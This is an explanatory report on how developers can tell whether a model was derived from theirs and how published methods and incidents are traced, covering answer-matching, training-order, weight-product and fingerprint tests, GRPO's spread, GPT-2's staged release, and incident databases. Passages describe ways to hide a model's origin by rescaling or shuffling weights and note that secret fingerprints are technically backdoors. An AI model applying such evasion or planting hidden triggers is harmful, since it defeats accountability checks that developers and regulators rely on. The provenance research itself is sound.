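4. The tester does the same with several control models, which are good at similar things but are definitely not ancestors of the suspect.
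5. If the suspect matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches any of the controls, the tester concludes that it is a derivative.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the software firm's model matches the suspected parent on 620 and the closest control on 480. The average of the two shares is 0.55, so

z = (0.62 − 0.48)/√(0.55 × 0.45 × 2/1,000) = 0.14/0.0222 ≈ 6.3.

If the two true matching rates were equal, a gap this large would appear less than once in a billion tests. The formula treats the two counts as independent samples, but they aren't quite independent because all the models answered the same prompts. A stricter calculation would use only the prompts on which just one of the two models matched, and would probably give a slightly higher z, since models tend to match on the same prompts.

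Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. The tester had to pick each model's parent from a list, or decide that the parent wasn't on it. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the tester named were correct (the precision), and the tester found 80–90% of the true parents (the recall). Precision was close to 100% when the tester only had to confirm or reject one suspected parent, which is closer to the situation of a developer asking whether another model was built from its own.

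More prompts don't necessarily make the results more trustworthy. On the benchmark with smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test also detects real but slight similarities between unrelated models. A z of 6.3 makes luck a very unlikely explanation, but it can't be used to tell whether the two models learned from the same data.

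The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other. If a suspect specialises in code and none of the controls do, almost any other coding model will look like its parent. For the refund letters, the developer would want controls good at polite business English.

The developer must also be able to send any prompt it likes and read the first token of each reply, but the customer-service app adds its own instructions to every request and returns a finished letter. The firm might also alter the model's answers to hide where the model came from. Nikolić and colleagues did not try to defend against that.

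### Two unrelated models that look alike

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair of models on which this kind of test fails. Both belong to Pythia, a family of open models made for research. One was trained on a large collection of text, and the other was trained separately on the same collection with duplicates removed. Neither is derived from the other, but their next tokens matched on 79.8% of prompts, while a fine-tuned version of the first model matched it on only 77.1%.

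With the controls that Nikolić and colleagues had used, the test would have declared the two independent models related, at a p-value of about one in 100,000. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the models were in fact unrelated.)

This objection is serious, though the example is extreme. The two models have the same makers, the same design and nearly the same training data, which would be unusual for competitors. The prompts also came from text that the models had probably trained on, whereas Nikolić and colleagues used random prompts. A control trained on the same data might well have exposed the mistake. But a tester won't always have such a control, and AI companies do train on many of the same web pages, so a developer needs stronger evidence than a resemblance to accuse a rival in public.

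### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues base their own test on the order of the training examples, which two separate training runs won't share by accident because developers usually shuffle their data before training. A model partly forgets earlier examples as it trains, so it ends up giving slightly higher probabilities to the examples it saw late. A derivative inherits this pattern.

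To run the test, the developer takes a sample of its training examples and finds out how likely the suspect model considers each one. It then ranks the examples twice, by likelihood and by position in the training run, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of examples and d is the difference between an example's two ranks. The value of ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

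Suppose the original model saw five examples in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the suspect's likelihoods rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, where 5 is the most likely. Four of the ranks are off by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders, eight give a ρ of 0.8 or more. If the suspect has no connection with the developer's training run, the shuffle made all 120 orders equally likely, so the probability of getting at least 0.8 by chance is exactly 8/120, or about 6.7%.

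The test's false positive rate is exact because the shuffle didn't depend on what the examples say, how predictable they are, or whether the suspect's maker trained on the same ones. If the developer sets the threshold at one in a million, the test will wrongly flag one independent model in a million on average. Answer matching has no such guarantee, since nobody knows in general how similar two unrelated models' answers will be.

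Five examples are too few in practice, because real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For large samples, the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of examples is roughly a z score. A correlation of 0.01 therefore gives a z score of only 1 with 10,000 examples, but 10 with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced the number of queries about tenfold by subtracting the log-likelihood that an unrelated reference model assigned to each example. This removes much of the variation that arises because some text is easy for any model to predict.

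The researchers ran the test on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with public training data. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. The test clearly missed three small Pythia derivatives, which fine-tuning had also made much worse at predicting ordinary text. It flagged none of the unrelated models.

A lot of further training did not erase the pattern either. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared a Pythia model from halfway through its training run with the finished model and got a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. This suggests that the test might work even on a model like Composer 2, for which Cursor did most of the training. But the second half of Pythia's training used the same kind of data as the first, while Cursor switched mostly to code and then to practice tasks, so the pattern might fade faster in Composer 2.

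The test also showed that the publishers of a Pythia model that researchers often use had probably mislabeled it by accident. According to its documentation, the model was trained on the collection without duplicates. But its likelihoods showed no correlation with the order of that training run, and a very strong correlation with the order of the run that included duplicates.

If an API returns only text, without probabilities, the tester can give the model the start of a training example and check whether it continues with the right token. In a trial with three million examples from OLMo, one attempt per example gave a p-value of about one in 6,000. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a commercial model would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. That is far less than a lawsuit would cost, but the test would require tens of millions of odd, very short requests, which the company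 running the model might notice and block.

The bigger practical problem is that usually only the developer knows the order of its training data. It can run the test privately, but outsiders can't check the result without the data, which many developers keep secret to avoid copyright claims or protect a commercial advantage. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

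Outsiders would also need to know that the order was genuine. A dishonest developer could find out which articles a rival's model assigns the highest probability and then write down an order to match. One safeguard would be for the developer to publish a hash of the true order on the day it releases its own model, so that any later change could be detected.

### Working from letters alone

If the developer can't query the software firm's model, it might still find some of the refund letters on a consumer forum. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of linking such text to a training run.

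The first method looks for short sequences of words that appear in both the text and the training data, then checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. It requires no retraining, but it needs a great deal of text. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.3. With 1.28 million tokens, equivalent to 6,400 letters of 200 tokens each, it was 0.025, which is moderate evidence. A social network could perhaps use this method to estimate how much of its content comes from a certain model, but it's no use for a handful of letters.

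The second way needs far less text but far more computing. The developer takes a copy of its model saved near the end of training and repeats the rest of the training several times, using the same data in a different order each time. If the letters came from the original model, it should assign them a higher probability than the retrained models do.

With an OLMo model of 7 billion weights, 640 tokens (about three letters) gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials. Kuditipudi and colleagues had only two retrained models to compare with, both of which OLMo's makers had already produced. Each was retrained on 50 billion tokens, or about 1% of the full run. This method also gives only approximate p-values, though checks on small models suggested that they tend to be too high rather than too low.

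Fine-tuning is a problem for this method too. In experiments with very small models, the method stopped working once the suspect model had trained on about 1% as many new documents as were in the original run. A firm with 5,000 old letters would be well below that. But the clerk may also have rewritten parts of each letter, and the experiments used only unedited text. An output watermark would be easier to check, if the developer had added one before release and it had survived the fine-tuning.

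### Comparing the weights

If a firm publishes its fine-tuned model, the developer can compare that model's weights with those of its own. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, while models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights. Measuring how close the corresponding weights are is often enough to show whether one model was built from the other.

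Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this simple comparison by changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's output. Inside the network, each hidden unit receives a signal through one weight and passes it on through another. If the weights are 3 and 4, the signal is multiplied by 12, and changing them to 6 and 2 gives the same result. The order of the units doesn't matter, so a program can also shuffle them, as long as it moves their weights with them.

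*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing products of weights. For each block of layers, it multiplies the matrix of outgoing weights by the matrix of incoming weights. The product, M, stays the same when someone rescales or reorders the hidden units, just as 3 × 4 and 6 × 2 both give 12.

Models of this type all tend to develop a similar pattern along the diagonal of M, whether or not they are related. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

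R = M − (tr(M)/d)I

The trace, tr(M), is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the similarity between the two models' remainders, R, averaged over all the blocks. It is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

They tried this on 45 pairs of small language models that they had trained themselves. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even though some of the related models had been trained further, compressed, or pruned of up to 70% of their weights. Among ten public models with the same design as Meta's LLaMA-2, the method also correctly identified the three that descended from it and the seven that did not.

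Thakur and Khoury's test has a much weaker formal statistical guarantee than the training-order test. They call a model related if it scores higher than every model in a set of separately trained models. With seven models in that set, an unrelated model would still score highest up to one time in eight. In practice, a score near 1 when all the others are near 0 justifies far more confidence than that limit alone would, but how much more is a matter of judgement.

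The two models also need the same number of layers and the same width, so the test can't compare a large model with a small one. It also classifies distilled models as unrelated, because they have their own weights. Even if Anthropic and the companies it accused of distilling Claude had all given their weights to a neutral expert, this test would not have detected any distillation.

### Finding the parent in a large family

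A high similarity score doesn't show which of two models came first. Release dates usually settle that when two companies are in dispute, but they are less helpful in a family of hundreds of fine-tunes, many of them made from other fine-tunes. Knowing which model was made from which matters when someone finds a security flaw in one of them, because the models made from it may have inherited the flaw, while the model it came from may not have it.

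Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use two effects of fine-tuning: a model assigns higher likelihoods to the examples it trained on, and models later fine-tuned from it partly keep this gain. If someone fine-tunes model A on maths to make B, and then fine-tunes B on translation to make C, C will have gained only on translation relative to B, but on both maths and translation relative to A.

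To score one model as the possible parent of another, Ogawa and colleagues take the largest gain and subtract the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. Suppose C gained 0.5 on maths and 0.4 on translation over A, and kept all of B's gain on maths. B then scores 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 as C's parent and A scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so B is the better candidate. Scoring the pair the wrong way round, with C as B's parent, gives −0.4 because there is no gain and a loss of 0.4. A program then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

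On 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, this method found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about one time in six for random guessing on the smaller trees. But the 74% required the actual examples used for fine-tuning. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, accuracy fell to 56%, only slightly better than the 51% from a simpler method based on matching answers. The 56% figure is more realistic, because the software firm is unlikely to give its old refund letters to someone investigating it.

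The method also needs an API that returns probabilities and a list of every task used for fine-tuning. It assumes that no model is missing from the tree, which is doubtful when companies keep many fine-tunes private. The researchers had made all the trees themselves. When Ogawa and colleagues compared the models' weights instead, they recovered every link but couldn't tell which model was built from which. They describe an earlier method, MoTHer, that also uses weights and can work out the direction. For models that anyone can download, weights therefore seem to be the better evidence.

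### Planted fingerprints

The tests above don't require the developer to change its model, but a developer can make identification easier by planting a fingerprint before release. In the simplest example, given by Bengio and colleagues, the developer trains the model to state its name and version when asked "Who are you?" This helps with honest users, but dishonest users can tell the model to give a different name. The answer can also mislead because a model trained on web pages containing ChatGPT conversations may call itself ChatGPT.

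A secret fingerprint is harder to find. The developer might train its model to answer a meaningless phrase with a randomly chosen 12-digit number. An unrelated model would have about a one in a trillion chance of giving the same number. If the software firm's model gives it, that one answer is better evidence than thousands of matched tokens.

A developer can't add a fingerprint to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and later training can damage a fingerprint that was planted before release. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of schemes for marking models, in which Lukas and colleagues found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. Some newer fingerprints may last longer, but a developer can't predict everything that people will do to its model. If the firm's model doesn't respond to the phrase, it could be unrelated, or it could be a derivative that has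 lost the fingerprint.

Another difficulty is that the developer would have to reveal the phrase and the number to convince a court. Other people could then block the phrase, train their models to ignore it, or teach it to an unrelated model to create false evidence. A developer could plant several fingerprints and reveal one at a time, but each one changes the model a little more. Users may also object, since a hidden response to a secret phrase is technically a backdoor. Attackers use backdoors too, so security teams search for them.

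Developers can also hide a pattern in a model's weights, where ordinary users would never see it. But a developer needs the suspect model's weights to check for the pattern, so this method would not have helped anyone investigate Composer 2.

### What a match leaves open

A developer can only test a model that it suspects and can access. Composer 2 was a well-known product that anyone could pay to use, and people were curious about it. The software firm's app has a few business customers, and the original model's developer may never have heard of the app.

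A large developer could scan public models without first suspecting a particular one. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed about 75 minutes on one data-centre chip to score a million short training examples with a model of about 7 billion weights. At that rate, scanning 100,000 models would take one chip 14 years, or 100 chips less than two months. But the scan would miss every private model, and many public models are already labelled with the model they were built from. Bengio and colleagues warn that very broad tracking of models could turn into surveillance of legitimate research.

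Even if the developer tests the firm's model and gets a match, the firm may have started from someone else's derivative without knowing where that came from, or it may have had permission. If Moonshot had tested Composer 2 and found that it came from Kimi, it would still have had to check its agreement with Fireworks AI to learn whether Cursor had done anything wrong.

The match also doesn't show how people use the model. The developer would know that the firm's model was built from its own, but not that the model writes refund letters, how many it has written, or whether they were right. To find out, the developer would have to ask the firm, which might not answer.

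Governments are in a better position than developers to ask companies about the models they use. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had told the committees it would explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk. By then Cursor had released Composer 2.5, also based on Kimi K2.5, and was training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot could not have learned about these plans by testing Composer.

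Some derivatives never become products. Cursor reports in its technical report that it also gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models three different amounts of extra training to study how this affected the later stages. Alibaba could read about the experiment because Cursor chose to describe it. Testing Composer 2 would not have revealed it.

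## Who can tell how a published method is used?

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes its open-weight model with a technique that its programmers found in a DeepSeek paper. A lineage test might link the fine-tuned model to the company whose weights the firm started from, but not to DeepSeek, because the model contains none of DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek also has no server log or download record of the firm, because the programmers only read a paper, and DeepSeek isn't told who reads its papers.

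### How GRPO works, and why it leaves no mark

The technique is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about teaching a model to solve maths problems. An older method, PPO, uses a second model to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. The firm could use it like this:

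1. The model writes eight versions of a refund letter.
2. A program gives 1 point to each letter that states the right amount and 0 to the others. Two letters get it right.
3. The program subtracts the group's average (0.25) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). Right letters now score about 1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the wording of the right letters becomes more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to the next request.

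According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves memory because the trainer needs two copies of the model instead of three.

Researchers can get almost the same result with a different method. The experiments in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used RLOO, which the paper credits to work from 2019 and 2024. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others. In the example, a right letter scores 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and a wrong one 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. These numbers are smaller, but under both methods a right letter counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the model learns much the same thing from this request.

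Models trained with RLOO and GRPO can also perform almost identically. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained to find where to click on a screen averaged 65.7% with RLOO and 65.3% with GRPO. A lab that compares answers within a group may have read DeepSeek's paper, read about RLOO, or had the idea itself, and no one can tell which from its model.

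Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said he couldn't be 100% sure that it hadn't, but that other labs' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's recipe probably didn't need OpenAI's outputs. Showing that a developer could have reached a result independently weakens the case that it copied, but doesn't rule copying out.

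### GRPO in papers and code

DeepSeek can still learn a lot about GRPO's spread, because researchers often publish their work on it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) cites four attempts, all made by March 2025, to reproduce R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO. It also identifies a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers longer and longer, and presents a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several more variants, including SA-GRPO, SAGE-GRPO and GRPO-LEAD. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train a language model on the board game Go.

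Wolfe's *GRPO++* describes GRPO as the algorithm behind most open-source reasoning models. Outsiders can't make a similar estimate for closed models. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, and a company that won't discuss those has little reason to name its training algorithm.

Code gives DeepSeek another way to find users. Hugging Face maintains a free library called TRL that lets a programmer run GRPO in about ten lines. The library's standard model card credits *DeepSeekMath*, so people can leave a trace without meaning to. For example, pop123ux's *Model Card for GRPO* lists this credit, the very small model that the training started from, and the software versions, but not the purpose of the training. Since pop123ux called the model simply "GRPO", it may well have been an exercise. A search for GRPO models would count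 it the same as a model that a hospital relies on.

Many other publishers give no such credit. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* examined lists covering about 98,000 models. The lists linked to a paper for only 13.5% of the models, and the field for training information was empty for all of them. Software compiled the lists, so it may have missed details on the models' pages.

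It is also unclear what should count as using GRPO. DeepSeek's original formula included a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, but Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains that TRL now leaves it out by default. TRL also handles long answers differently because of the bias that outside researchers found. Someone who runs "GRPO" with these settings is using DeepSeek's idea with other people's corrections, so any count of users depends on how many corrections a version can include and still count as GRPO.

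### Five traces and the people they miss

Authors have little right to know how others use a method they have published. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, explains that authors who publish at a conference can't stop others from using their ideas and can only demand a citation. They could patent a technique and license it, which would show them who uses it with permission, but few AI researchers do this.

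| Trace | What it can establish | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a paper | The writers knew of the method and may have used it | Companies and armed forces that don't publish |
| Patent | Someone sought rights over an invention related to the method | Companies that prefer trade secrets, and most small users |
| Public code | A project is able to run the method | Private projects, and people who wrote their own version under another name |
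| Model documentation | The publisher says it used the method | Closed models, and publishers who leave out the details |
| Staff account | Someone inside the organisation saw the method in use | Organisations whose staff are bound to secrecy, or whom nobody has asked |

A weapons laboratory could easily escape all five if it trained a model with GRPO on a sealed network and, unlike the makers of ChatBIT, published nothing.

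A search can miss even published work. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* counts surveillance research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, but covers only publications in English. CSET found that China produced by far the most of this research, and including other languages would probably widen its lead.

### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Patents can reveal something about what companies want to do with published research. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues collected patents that cited papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the press release, gives the totals as more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents.

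The study linked a paper to a patent if the patent cited it. For example, a patent for a shop camera that follows customers might cite a paper on recognising people from behind. 404 Media, which covered an earlier version of the study, reported that the researchers manually read 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them. They searched the larger collection for words associated with surveillance.

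In the sample they read, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States produced the most such papers, followed by China and Britain, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works. Among institutions, Microsoft produced the most, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

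Birhane said the study had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the usual story that only a small part of computer vision research was harmful. The evidence that the field concentrates on people is strong. Allowing for chance in a sample of 100, the true figure for patents is probably between 78% and 92%. But Scimex's headline, that most of this research is "for spying on people", goes too far, because a driverless car that brakes for pedestrians also extracts data about people. The conference also grew a lot over the period, which probably explains part of the fivefold rise.

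The word search may have missed some cases, though. The researchers found that papers often refer to people as "objects", and a search for words about surveillance could miss a patent that did the same.

A patent doesn't prove that anyone built or used the invention. A company may file one to block a competitor, or drop the product a year later. A patent that cites a paper may not use the paper's method either, because applicants and patent examiners cite earlier work partly to establish what is new about an invention. The cited paper might describe an approach that the inventor rejected. A police force could also use a published method for years without anyone patenting anything, so a lack of patents doesn't show that a method is unused.

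### GPT-2, a model that others rebuilt

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, partly because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news. The version it released was only 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits.

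Other groups didn't need to wait. Shevlane's thesis, based on 42 interviews, describes several projects:

- In late May, researchers in Seattle announced Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news articles. They initially gave the largest version only to researchers who emailed them.
- In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full-size GPT-2. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". His model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, and he decided not to release it.
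- In August, two graduate students at Brown University put a full-size replica online for anyone to download.
- In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was also easier to steer.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they involved secret systems and it often didn't know whom to contact. The conversations also depended on people coming forward. Leahy emailed OpenAI and had a call with its staff the next day. The Brown students emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice, got no reply, and never discussed their release with OpenAI's policy team.

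Google was better placed to know about these projects because all four used its cloud computing service. It gave Leahy about $43,000 worth of computing power and the Brown students about $500,000 worth. One of the students told Shevlane that Google's team had asked them to release the model quietly. He thought Google wanted more papers from people using its chips, which would have given it a reason to encourage the replication.

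OpenAI also learned from four research partners with access to the unreleased model. OpenAI reported that a team at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. These studies examined what people could do with GPT-2. The small difference in credibility made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model, which it did in November.

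OpenAI knew much less about what people were actually doing. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged it couldn't be aware of every threat. It had built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI probably wouldn't have noticed a spammer running a replica on a private machine.

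### Guessing before publication

Authors can try to work out how people will use a method before they publish it. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane about generating fake news about Brexit with GPT-2 and posting the samples to colleagues, who became more alarmed. But Shevlane argued that looking for risks that were new with GPT-2 drew attention to text generation and away from other uses, such as automated surveillance of people's writing, which existing models could already do about as well.

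OpenAI could see more of how its models were used the following year, when it began offering GPT-3 through an API. It later wrote that misuse of its hosted models often took different forms from those it had feared most. The inventors of a training algorithm will probably predict misuse even less accurately. For example, a reviewer reading *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024 would have had little reason to think about software that clicks on screens.

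Conferences have asked authors to try to predict how their work will be used. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a statement of broader impact with each paper. Shevlane identified two obstacles: authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics, and research was often far from any application.

Authors can learn more about how their method is used by releasing code, since users report bugs, ask questions and make public copies. But people often prefer someone else's version. Quentin Gallouédec added DeepSeek's GRPO to Hugging Face's TRL library, so a programmer who has trouble with it will probably ask Hugging Face for help, and DeepSeek may never hear about it.

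DeepSeek would learn much more about how GRPO is used if it offered the method as a fine-tuning service, because customers would have to send it their prompts and their rules for scoring answers. A rule that gave points for convincing fake bank emails would be easy to notice. But anyone with such a rule could run GRPO privately instead. Hugging Face's example of GRPO training, on a very small model, takes about a day on eight chips.

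### Publishing or holding back

One reason to publish a method is that outsiders can then examine and improve it. Researchers outside DeepSeek, for example, found the length bias in its GRPO method and published a fix. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought withholding models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers would have no defence ready when attackers built their own. Publishing also helps authors learn how their method is used, because people who build on it can cite the paper, which they couldn't do if they had rediscovered a secret method themselves.

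Those who favour restraint answer that authors can't withdraw a method once others know it, and will see little of any harm that follows. Some also care about the habits researchers form. Leahy had planned to release his model until a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of very advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 was fairly harmless but that the field needed practice at being careful before it built something dangerous. Leahy changed his mind during the conversation.

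Holding back seems to have some value, although critics often call it futile because AI research advances in small steps and most of what a rival needs is usually public already. Shevlane estimates that GPT-2's staged release kept a comparable model out of a malicious person's reach for about four to seven months. OpenAI and its partners used some of that time to study detection and misuse.

A training algorithm is harder to hold back than a model, because it has no smaller version to release first and a skilled reader may need only a page of explanation to use it. Delaying publication makes most sense when other groups are unlikely to find the same method soon and someone can use the extra months. Delaying GRPO would probably have achieved little, since researchers had published a closely related method in 2019.

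## What do incident reports add?

When the energy supplier wrongly refuses a refund, the person who loses the money has never used the model, and the developer can't tell from its logs that anything went wrong. An incident report can reveal the mistake because it comes from someone who knows what happened after the letter arrived, such as the customer, a consumer charity or a journalist.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most of them harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Malicious use, such as deepfake scams, was the most common cause and played a part in 198 incidents. False statements by the model played a part in 56. In one milder example, several magazines closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories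 were overwhelming their editors, but a developer's logs would have shown only requests for short stories.

These proportions partly reflect what makes the news. A deepfake of a politician is more likely to be reported than a student slowly losing the habit of thinking for themselves, and Li and colleagues warn that such gradual harms rarely appear in incident databases.

At companies that run AI services, people also notice problems that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

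### From a wrong refusal to the developer

Suppose the supplier wrongly refuses refunds to 1,600 customers because the model misreads a certain kind of bill. For the developer to hear about one of these cases, four things have to happen:

1. The customer realises that the refusal was wrong and complains. Many will believe a polite, confident letter.
2. Someone notices that AI was involved. The letter carries the supplier's name, and the supplier may blame the clerk.
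3. Someone identifies the model. The supplier knows which app it bought, but perhaps only the software firm knows which model the app was using that month.
4. Someone tells the model's developer. The firm may instead change its app's instructions, see that the letters improve, and consider the matter closed.

If each of the four steps succeeds half the time, the developer learns of 100 out of every 1,600 cases, or one in 16.

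Improving one or two steps makes a big difference. If every letter were labeled with the model that drafted it, the second and third steps might each succeed 90% of the time, and the developer would hear about 324 cases instead of 100.

Nobody knows the success rates, so the developer can't infer the number of cases from the number of reports. 100 reports would mean about 316 wrong refusals if each step succeeded three-quarters of the time, but 25,600 if each succeeded a quarter of the time. The steps also aren't independent, since one journalist who works out what went wrong could bring all 1,600 cases to the developer's attention at once.

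Incident records suggest that many cases are lost at the third step. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 9,001 incidents from public databases. For 1,706 (45%) of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious actors or misuse, the record didn't include the name of any organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system, let alone the name of the model inside it.

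Even when an incident record names a company, it is often the one whose name is on the product. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Also counting companies that had supplied a component, such as a general-purpose model inside someone else's product, added only 53 incidents. The study did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so this figure understates how often records name a model's developer, but it still suggests that most records don't. A developer can sometimes identify an unnamed model by testing it, but only if someone has told the developer which product to test.

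Incident reports also arrive late. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date a database gave the incident, among cases where they knew both. OpenAI normally deletes the text in its abuse logs within 30 days. A developer with the same policy that first learned of a typical case from a database would have lost the text of the earliest requests, although it might still have recent ones if the problem was continuing.

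### What the databases count

Three public collections of incident reports are used most. Anyone can report an alleged harm or near-harm to the AI Incident Database, where volunteer editors group reports about the same event. AIAAIC is a similar collection, also edited by hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news stories about AI incidents.

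According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), the AI Incident Database had 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports. By September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues could draw 2,872 incidents from that database and AIAAIC combined, and another 6,129 from the OECD's monitor, after merging duplicates and removing stories in which no harm occurred.

A rising count of incident reports can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are writing about it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They focused on conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

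The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were duplicates or general articles about the problem, and removing those left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

They then used surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published figures about its users to estimate how many conversations went badly, arriving at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from around 60% to a third, while the number of entries in the monitor rose almost tenfold.

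The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. Bad conversations are also a much broader category than deaths reported in newspapers. Even so, the figures from OpenAI's own service made it possible to estimate how common the conversations were, though they couldn't show what any of them led to. The news reports were almost useless for counting cases, but they described a few deaths in detail.

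The databases also over-represent dramatic events, large companies and stories in English, and they contain little that would help a developer find a fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, whereas developers and the companies that deploy AI can collect comprehensive data on their own systems.

The founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where incident reports have helped make flying much safer. But *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which collects voluntary safety reports from people in aviation, says its reports can't be used to estimate how often something happens. AI incident reports also seem to do badly at identifying the model involved. A customer who receives a refusal letter doesn't know which model wrote it, whereas a pilot knows which aircraft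 they were flying.

### Other ways to reach a developer

Complaints from users are the simplest channel. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers offered email addresses, feedback forms and community forums, but rarely published summaries of what they received or explained what happened to a complaint. Meta even has a form for feedback on the output of its open-weight Llama models. These channels work best for people who use a developer's own product. The clerk would probably complain to the software firm, and the customer to the supplier, rather than to the model's developer.

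Flaw disclosure avoids most of the losses in the refund case. A researcher who finds that a model will reveal other people's data can tell the developer which model it was and how to repeat the test, before anyone is harmed. Some developers pay for such reports through bug bounties. A flaw report shows what a model can do, but not whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

Researchers may hesitate to look for flaws because companies' terms of service often prohibit the necessary tests. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports such protection and adds that a flaw in one model often affects others. The same trick can get past several companies' safeguards, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. The report calls for a way to report flaws to every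 developer and app maker they affect.

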